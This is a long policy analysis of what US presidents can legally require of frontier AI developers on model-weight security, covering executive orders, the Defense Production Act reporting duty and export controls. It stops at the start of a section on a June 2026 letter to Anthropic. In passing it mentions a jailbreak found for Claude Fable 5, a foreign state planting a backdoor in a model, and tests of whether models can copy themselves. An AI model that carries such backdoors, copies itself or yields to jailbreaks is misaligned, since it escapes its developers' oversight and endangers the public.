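# What US presidents can and cannot make private AI developers do about security

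## Where presidential power over private companies comes from

A handful of US companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each training run produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which holds what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Presidents Biden and Trump have both pressed developers on security, but as of early October 2026 Congress had passed no statute that requires private developers to protect their weights from theft.

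A president can sign an order telling an AI company to guard its model weights, but the company has to obey only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to issue it. Neither has clearly done so for most of what weight security involves. Presidents have looked hard for exceptions, and some exist.

### What weight security asks of a company

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation. Its researchers interviewed about thirty people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal model weights (from password cracking to bribery to armed break-in), and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system can probably stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

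| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | A software interface that makes copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
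| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

(Confidential computing means hardware that shields data from the rest of the machine even while the machine is using it.)

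The lower levels are ordinary good practice, but the upper ones change how a company works. Some of RAND's interviewees thought that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. A first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now exists. RAND's own lists are looser than a standard. The researchers offered them as a guide for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime, which matters for anyone who wants to write "SL4" into a legal command.

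Developers already have a commercial reason to protect weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model. But the developer bears only part of the harm. If a hostile government or a terrorist group uses stolen weights to attack hospitals or power grids, other people bear the damage. An essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and written by some of the people behind the RAND levels, adds that a foreign state could plant a hidden backdoor in a model for use in wartime without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. It also argues that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them. The essay's writers want a large government programme, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but the underlying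 point is standard economics (an externality) and holds without the programme. This explains why a president might want to compel developers, but it gives him no power to do so.

### What an order or a memorandum can do

An executive order is a written directive that the president signs and normally publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Constitution does not mention executive orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but courts and Congress accept that presidents have that power. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs.

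That early example is typical, since orders are mainly addressed to the president's own staff. Agencies and officials must follow a lawful order because they work for him, which private companies do not. A House committee wrote in 1957 that orders govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". To bind a company directly, an order needs authority from the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegates power to the president. An order with such authority can have the force of law, but otherwise it is a statement of policy.

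A presidential memorandum is much like an executive order. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a directive's title doesn't change its legal effect. The main technical difference is publication. The government must publish an executive order unless it concerns only agencies and officials or lacks general legal effect, but it publishes a memorandum only when the president determines that it has general applicability and legal effect. Presidents therefore often use memoranda for national security matters, and sometimes classify parts of them. Secrecy can make a directive harder to enforce against people outside the government. Richards notes that enforcing a directive without adequate notice may violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

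A presidential directive has no legal force, whatever its form, unless the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to issue it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum seeking to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice had no legal effect because neither source authorized it, even though presidents have the most room to act in foreign affairs.

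Most modern orders and many memoranda end with the same standard clauses, which limit what agencies can do under them. One clause instructs agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so an agency that lacks the power to impose a duty on a developer does not gain it from the order. Another makes the order subject to the availability of appropriations, which are the sums Congress allows agencies to spend for the purposes it names. If the president tells an agency to inspect data centres but Congress has given it no money for inspectors, the inspections will not happen.

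The last of these lines states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Courts would mostly hold this anyway. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, explains that judges leave the creation of private rights to sue to the legislature, so an order based on the president's inherent powers cannot create one, and an order based on a statute usually does not. A developer therefore cannot sue an agency for failing to provide the threat briefings an order promised, and a citizen worried about stolen model weights cannot sue to have the order enforced. A company can still challenge an agency that oversteps its statute, because its right to do so comes from other law.

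Presidential orders are also easy to undo. A later president can revoke one with another order, and Congress can pass a statute canceling an order based on power it delegated. Congress can also codify an order by writing its terms into a statute, after which no president can revoke them alone.

### The steel mills and an imagined order on weights

The leading case on presidential power over private business dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued. Less than two months after the order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such a power "must stem either from an act of Congress or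 from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. He also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered government seizure as a way to settle labour disputes, rejected it and chosen other procedures.

Judges today rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had once been a president's legal adviser himself and wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "practical advantages and grave dangers". Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress has done about them:

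- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own power plus everything that Congress can delegate, and a court starts from a strong presumption in his favour.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own independent powers in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where congressional silence may in practice invite him to act and the result turns on events more than on theory.
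- The act conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress. Here the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided ways to seize property and Truman had not used them. He admitted that the scheme was somewhat over-simplified. The Court agreed in 1981, describing a spectrum from explicit authorisation by Congress to explicit prohibition.

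Now imagine an order with one working sentence: every developer of a frontier model must bring its systems up to SL4 within a year.

The government's lawyers would first look for a statute, because an order authorised by Congress falls into Jackson's strongest category. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reviews statutes that might support a broader regime to track and license AI hardware, training and release. It deliberately includes far-fetched candidates. Each of the more promising statutes covers only part of the problem. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president collect information from industry and move defence contracts to the front of the queue. Export control law governs transfers of technology to foreigners. The International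 Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, allows sanctions in an emergency. Nothing in the paper's table amounts to a general power to tell a private developer how to secure its own property inside the United States. Its short answer on legal authority for the full regime was "no". That does not settle whether the president could impose a security duty, which would require much less of a company than a licence to operate, but such a duty would still need a legal basis.

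Without a statute, the order falls into the twilight zone, and the president would have to rely on his role as commander in chief. Truman made much the same argument while American troops were in combat, and lost. Long practice can help a president's case. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld presidential withdrawals of public land that no statute had specifically authorised, partly because presidents had issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had gone along with them. AI security has no comparable history. The federal government first demanded information on how developers protect their weights in 2023.

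A developer's lawyers would try to show that the order conflicts with the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest. They could point to bills on weight security that Congress has not passed. That is weaker evidence than Black had, because in 1947 Congress rejected one tool and enacted a different one, while a bill that never gets a vote may show only that Congress was busy. The limits in existing statutes would give them a stronger argument. The Defense Production Act bars presidents from using its contract and allocation powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless they make specific findings about scarcity and defence need.

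The word "every" causes a separate problem, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND left such models out of its scheme because there is no point in securing copies of a public file. The order would in effect ban these developers from releasing their weights openly, and they would challenge it under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that challenge would probably fail, because courts tend to protect code as speech when it communicates ideas to people, and weights mostly do not. They also stress that the Supreme Court has never settled how far the First Amendment covers software.

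My imagined order would therefore probably fail in court.

The president clearly has the power to order every federal agency that holds frontier weights to reach SL4, because he directs those agencies. To get a private developer to do the same, he has to use a law that already covers the developer or offer something it wants.

### How a president reaches a company anyway

The president's strongest route is authority delegated by Congress. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump signed an order that made the findings the Defense Production Act requires and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to ensure that private meat and poultry processors kept operating. As Richards points out, the administration could have defended those actions in court as the use of a power that Congress had granted. An executive order can therefore force a private company to act when a statute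 provides the power, so *Not regulation. Not even oversight. Trump's AI order won't be enough* (The Strategist, 2026) goes too far in claiming that no such order would stand up in court. The president gets only the power Congress wrote, with its conditions, and not a general power over the industry. President Biden used the information-gathering part of the same act in 2023 to make developers report their security measures, and the Commerce Department has used export controls to cover model weights that might leave the country.

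The government can also set security requirements through its contracts for AI services. Like any large customer, it can refuse to buy from a supplier whose security it distrusts. A supplier that signs is bound because it agreed to the terms, so the government doesn't need a statute that regulates AI developers. Procurement law does limit which terms agencies may demand and how they may punish a supplier that refuses.

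A developer that wants a federal grant, a loan or a site for a data centre on federal land may also have to accept security conditions. But Congress controls federal spending, so the president cannot freely add conditions of his own. When President Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, the federal appeals court for the western states applied Jackson's categories and ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the condition.

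The remaining source of power is persuasion. A president can invite chief executives to the White House, ask for a commitment and publish it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to share their most powerful new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company can legally decline such a request, but it may hesitate because the same government awards contracts and grants export licences. Because a request imposes no legal duty, a company also has very little to challenge in court.

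### What courts can undo

When a president uses a delegated power, an agency usually carries it out, and most lawsuits challenge the agency's action. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish a final rule with its reasons, a process called rulemaking. A company that the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down on the grounds that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required step, or acted without a reasonable explanation. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

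The Supreme Court has held that the president himself is not subject to direct review under that act. But courts let a company sue the officials who enforce his order, so a developer challenging a presidential security directive would probably sue the Secretary of Commerce instead. The developer would have to show that the directive harms it in some concrete way, which is hard to do while agencies are still drafting.

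Rulemaking also takes time, and Mark and Scher worry that it is too slow for AI. Delay is a particular problem for security rules because attackers change their methods while the agency is reading public comments.

The major questions doctrine, a rule for reading statutes, adds to these ordinary checks. When an agency or a president claims power over something of great economic or political importance, a court that applies the doctrine looks for clear authorisation from Congress and does not accept vague or general wording. Mark and Scher conclude from this that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any agency could run an approval system for AI models.

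The most recent major test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, one of the statutes that Bullock and colleagues had ranked among the promising ones for AI. The act lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this power does not include tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the Court affirmed a lower court decision that had invalidated two sets of the tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion.

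The six justices in the majority gave different reasons for their decision. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026), rejected the argument that it does not apply to cases involving emergency powers or foreign affairs. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined him only in finding that the ordinary text of the act did not support tariffs. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply fractured over the doctrine, and by July The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) described the doctrine as "more tenuous" than before.

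The split among the justices may matter less for weight security than it seems. Suppose an administration read the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as a power to set security levels for all frontier developers. Some justices would ask whether Congress had clearly granted so large a power. Others would ask whether "allocate" ordinarily means "secure". The government could lose with both groups, as it did in the tariff case. The size of the burden would still affect the first question. A rule requiring something like SL2, which is close to common practice, would be a modest burden on a few rich companies, and a court might not see it as a major question. By contrast, IFP's essay puts the cost of building full SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars.

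### Contractors and non-contractors

The routes above divide companies into contractors and non-contractors. A contractor has signed an agreement with the federal government, or supplies someone who has, and the agreement can include security duties. If the contractor breaks them, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. The government has nothing to withhold from a non-contractor and can compel it only through a statute.

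Federal suppliers must already follow detailed security rules, and RAND included some of them in its security lists. Its SL3 list includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information, and its SL4 list includes the highest tier of FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use. A developer that sells to the government may therefore already meet part of SL3 or SL4, at least for the systems its contract covers.

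The same developer can be a federal contractor for one model or system and not for another. It might run a version of its model for the Defense Department in a locked-down government cloud, sell the ordinary version to the public from commercial data centres, and train the next model on a third set of machines that no federal customer has paid for. RAND distinguishes five places where model weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. A contract for the government version may cover only one of them.

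If the government's copy of a model and the commercial copy contain the same weights, a strict government contract protects those weights only as well as the developer protects the commercial copy, because a thief can steal either one. The contract may also not cover the most valuable file, the unreleased model still in training. A president who wants security terms to cover that file has to persuade the developer to accept a contract that covers the whole company, or find a statute that applies whether or not the developer agrees.

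## The 2023 duty to report security measures under the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to direct the Secretary of Commerce to make AI companies tell the government how they protect their model weights. This required companies only to provide information. The duty did not depend on a contract, so a developer that had never sold anything to a federal agency had to answer the same questions as a defence supplier.

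### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) defines this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and use of software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against such uses.

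Nobody can confidently apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also gave Commerce numerical thresholds to use until it set its own. A model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

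Model developers had to report more, and "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protections that kept the training process safe from tampering by "sophisticated threats";
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response.

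The requirement to report "measures taken" set no minimum level of security. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server would have complied by truthfully reporting that. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce reject a report because the security it described was poor, order the company to improve its security, or stop a training run in the meantime.

Elsewhere, the order told agencies that regulate critical infrastructure, such as power and banking, to take steps to mandate AI safety guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Those agencies already had statutes to rely on. For AI developers, the order called only for guidelines and best practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including guidance on secure software development, which companies were free to ignore.

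A reporting duty can still change behaviour. An official who learns that one developer is far behind the others can call its chief executive, and a company may fix a weakness before reporting it to the government. Little public evidence shows whether either happened, partly because the Defense Production Act (DPA) requires agencies to keep most information they collect under it confidential.

### The power to ask

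The order cites the DPA as a whole without naming a provision. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the order relies mainly on section 705, because it copies that section's words "information", "reports" and "records", and because in January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the demand as a survey under the act.

Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". He can require reports and inspect records, premises and property as far as he considers it "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. The section also covers studies of the US industrial base's ability to support national defence. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order.

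Commerce has mostly used its power to collect information under the Defense Production Act to survey particular industries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security finished a study of communications technology supply chains in February 2022, and had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back 3D printing for defence. Unlike these surveys, the 2023 duty had no end date, and it covered the dangers of a product as well as the condition of an industry.

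The maximum fine for ignoring a section 705 demand is $10,000, which looks trivial for a frontier developer. The government can apply more pressure by getting a court order to enforce a subpoena, since a company that defies the order faces much heavier penalties.

The Commerce Department announced on 29 January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports. By July, it had published no rule and almost nothing about what it was asking. The words "or otherwise" in the act allowed this because they let the president obtain information without first writing a regulation.

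On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they were carrying out a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send each company questions on the subjects listed in the order, including the protection of model weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce knew of no more than 15 companies that met the thresholds. Like the order, the proposal set no minimum level of security.

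The bureau took comments for a month but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the proposal. The revocation left the statutory power in place, because Congress granted that power and a separate 2012 order delegates it. Commerce could send developers the same questions again while section 705 remains in force.

### The complaint that the act is about production

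Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned the duty's legality from the start. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, gives a full version of their case. Mehra argues that Congress wrote the DPA to make sure the country can produce and obtain the goods it needs for defence. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry and mining around the Korean War, and President Reagan used it for rare earths and microelectronics in weapons. She points out that AI is not in short supply, and that Biden's order sought what she calls "abstract knowledge" instead of materials.

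She reads the act strictly, and thinks that President Trump's 2020 order to keep meat plants open and President Biden's use of the act during the 2022 baby formula shortage both went beyond it. Yet she does not deny that section 705 is broad, and she accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority for the reporting duty from it. Her argument depends on the requirement that the information help to enforce or administer the act. The act serves "national defense", which Congress defined with a list: military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure protection and a few related activities. She wants courts to require a clear "nexus", or connection, between the questions and that list. The test comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court required such a link between an order by President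 Clinton and the procurement statute he relied on. She also thinks the major questions doctrine might apply, though she has no figure for what the reports would cost.

Bullock and colleagues call the public objections that the act concerns production and that AI is not a national emergency "legally dubious". The act's text supports them on both points. Section 705 mentions neither shortages nor emergencies, and an industry study is by nature done before anything has gone wrong. Congress has also moved the act away from its original purpose, adding energy production to the definition of national defence in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents now use the act as a general economic tool under "an ever-expanding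 definition of national defense". Congress itself wrote much of that expansion into the statute.

Connecting model weights to the list is harder. The act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or "cyber-based", so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would do crippling harm to national security. Stealing a model neither degrades nor destroys it, because the developer keeps a working copy. A government lawyer would do better to argue from what the thief might do next. If a stolen model can help someone attack power grids, which the definition covers, then knowing how well developers guard the model helps to protect the grids. Tampering is a simpler case, because an intruder who corrupts a model during training does degrade it, and the armed forces have an obvious interest in whether a supplier could detect that.

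Other parts of the duty fit the Act less well. The order required test results on whether a model could use software to "influence real or virtual events" or copy itself. Those results concern the dangers of a product more than the capacity of an industry. A reporting duty with no end date also looks more like regulation than a study. A court could have upheld the questions about weights and struck down some of the others.

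Mehra's argument is compatible with that result. She finds no link to defence in the order's concerns about ethical development, the labelling of AI-generated content and discrimination, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which created the duty, cites "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Mehra also writes that courts could reasonably be expected to defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. An order limited to the security of model weights would be very similar to that one if the president tied it to specific threats.

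In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) draw on Mehra to argue that the DPA could not support compulsory government testing of models before release. (Ball is also at Mercatus.) They describe the part of the act containing section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest, and understand section 705's power to collect information as a way to find weak points in supply chains. This is a good argument against making a company hand over a working model, but a weaker one against a questionnaire about access controls, since a developer whose weights a foreign state can steal is arguably that kind of weak point.

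No court ruled on any of this while the duty lasted. Section 705 also provides for inspecting premises and property, a power the order did not use. On its face, it would let a president send officials into a developer's data centre to check that the written answers were true. The officials could report poor security, but section 705 would not let them order the developer to fix it.

### Priority orders, loans and agreements

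The rest of the DPA offers two ways to go beyond questions, and neither requires the company to be a defence supplier already.

Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract, even where no defence order exists, and perform it ahead of other work. If the Pentagon used this power to buy access to a model running on an isolated network, a developer that offered such a service would have to provide it and serve the Pentagon first. As with an ordinary contract for a government version, the order would protect only the copy on that network.

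A developer that offered no such service would have a further defence, because Commerce's rules on priority orders let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it cannot perform. A supplier can also refuse if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Title I gives a customer priority for what a company sells, so it is poorly suited to making the company reorganise its staff access, networks and buildings.

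The power to allocate materials is also a poor fit, because a president would struggle to make the finding of scarcity that the act requires. Model weights may be critical to national defence, but they are not scarce in any ordinary sense, since copying them costs almost nothing.

Priority orders might work better as a way to help developers. In the 2022 formula shortage, the Biden administration required suppliers of key ingredients to serve formula makers before other customers. A president could similarly require equipment suppliers to give priority to a developer that wanted to build a secure facility but could not get the equipment. The president would have to show that the facility served national defence, and Mehra's objection to the formula order would apply here too.

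According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title III allows loans to "private business enterprises" for the creation, maintenance, expansion, "protection, or restoration of capacity", as well as loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Hardening, or strengthening a site or system against attack, fits the word "protection". The borrower does not need a defence contract, but the government must determine that the statute's conditions are met, including the link to national defence.

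Funding is a bigger obstacle than the act's wording. The act authorises $133 million a year in appropriations and lets the DPA fund carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money. Congress has often given more, at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year, but $10 billion of that was for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, including large amounts for chemicals, minerals and munitions. IFP estimates that full SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, so a few AI developers could use up the whole request.

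Loans, purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million also require notice to Congress, and such purchases and subsidies need an act of Congress. Presidents can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall. They often waive them for purchases and subsidies, as President Biden did for supply chains in February 2023 and President Trump did for energy projects in April 2026.

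The Trump administration has also used Title III to buy shares. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare earths miner, in a deal that positioned it to become the company's largest shareholder. If the government owned part of an AI developer, it could press for better security as a shareholder. But the act does not explicitly authorise share purchases, and the company has to be willing to sell. Most frontier developers can raise money elsewhere, so they could turn down a federal loan or investment if they disliked its security conditions.

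Section 708 of the act also lets companies make voluntary, government-sponsored agreements with protection from antitrust law, which otherwise makes rivals wary of coordinating. Developers could use it to adopt the same security measures for model weights at the same time. That would ease the competitive pressure IFP described, but it would not help with a developer that refused to join.

### Powers with an expiry date

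Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, for periods ranging from weeks to years, and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years. The earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the Gulf War, during which President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of the act's provisions.

The later lapse began when the powers expired on 30 September 2025. That November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, the annual defence policy act extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the briefing's updated 2026 edition.

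A third extension came before that date. According to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), President Trump signed a stopgap spending act on 2 September 2026. The act began as a bill on African trade, but the Senate replaced its entire text (Congressional Record, *AGOA Extension Act*). The new text changes the DPA's expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed act extends.

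As of mid-November 2026, the powers had less than a month left before they expired, and Congress had extended them without rewriting them. The main proposal to rewrite them is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the House Committee on Financial Services approved 41 to 0 in April. As of mid-August, it had no Senate counterpart. The bill would renew the act until 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. It would not give anyone the power to set security standards for developers.

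The bill would narrow Title I by letting a president use priority orders only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit may be weaker than it appears, because national emergencies can last for years. A separate provision of Biden's 2023 order, on cloud computing, relied on a cyber emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015.

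Congress has simpler options. In June, Representative Palmer of Alabama offered an amendment that would add a plain five-year extension to the next defence policy act (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that act's future as uncertain, with Democrats preparing to take both chambers in January. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) had earlier listed another short extension, possibly into early 2027, among the likely outcomes for programmes that expire on 11 December.

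These short extensions favour quick demands. Commerce could send developers a survey about weight security within days, but it could not propose a rule like the 2024 one, take comments and finish it by 11 December. A company that disliked the survey might stall until then. The government could respond that section 705 entitles the president to collect information while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But Congress did not exempt section 705 from expiry, although it did exempt section 708, on voluntary agreements, so a company could argue that the two-year period ends with the section.

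## Export controls: the 2025 rule on weights and the 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act lets the Commerce Department ask developers how they protect their model weights. Commerce also runs the country's export controls, which let it forbid a company to share technology with foreigners without a licence. It used this power in January 2025 to write a public rule on model weights, and again in June 2026 in a private letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. Neither the rule nor the letter depended on a federal contract or a new act of Congress.

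### What counts as an export

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. They apply to everything located in the United States and to everything of US origin abroad, but a company needs a licence only when a particular provision requires one for its transaction.

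Many licence requirements come from the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of sensitive item its own code. BIS can also require a licence because of who will receive an item or what they will do with it. It can impose that requirement on a single company by sending an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

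BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains the main definitions. Suppose a developer in California holds weights that need a licence. If it emails the file to an office in London, it has made an export, because any transmission out of the country counts. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa inspects the file in California, the developer has made a deemed export, because the law treats the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer with a green card is not a foreign person for this purpose. If an American engineer opens the file, or the developer sends it to another American company nearby, no export has taken place.

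Most of the legal argument about the 2026 letter concerned the word "release." Under its legal definition, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or its source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

Two exclusions from the export regulations matter for weights. The regulations do not cover technology that a company has "published", meaning made available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on, so a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has generally taken them out of export control. Sending or storing a file abroad is also not an export if the file stays encrypted from end to end to a federal standard and nobody deliberately stores it in one of a restricted group of countries. Knowingly giving someone the decryption key requires the same permission as giving them the file.

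### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Closed-weight models are those whose developers do not publish the weights. The rule did not cover open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a file once it is published.

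Under the new entry, a developer would need a licence or an exception to send covered weights abroad. The rule also applied to covered weights trained in foreign data centres on controlled US chips, even if the weights had never been in the United States. Those weights stayed under US export law wherever they went next, as did any fine-tuned or compressed copies.

BIS said that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic and social benefits if used by approved organisations "operating under secure conditions". The rule therefore allowed powerful AI to spread abroad, but mainly to places that BIS considered secure.

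The rule attached security conditions to export authorisations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a tiered security framework for getting authorisation to receive the most advanced US AI technology, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* lists new security requirements for storing advanced chips. BIS also updated its programme for approving individual data centres as buyers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet three paragraphs of the conditions for data centres.

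A data centre operator abroad had to accept those conditions to receive US technology. A US developer that kept its weights in a US data centre exported nothing, so it needed no licence and did not have to meet those conditions. The rule came closer than any other federal measure to a security standard for buildings that hold frontier AI, but it did not apply to the buildings where US developers train most of their models.

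It never took effect in practice either. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. On 7 April 2026 the published regulations still contained the provision on weights trained abroad, and in June Reddie described the 4E091 entry as unenforced. Commerce therefore had no working control on model weights when it decided that month that two models were too dangerous for foreigners to use.

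### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 more narrowly. According to Reddie, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from doing harmful things. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

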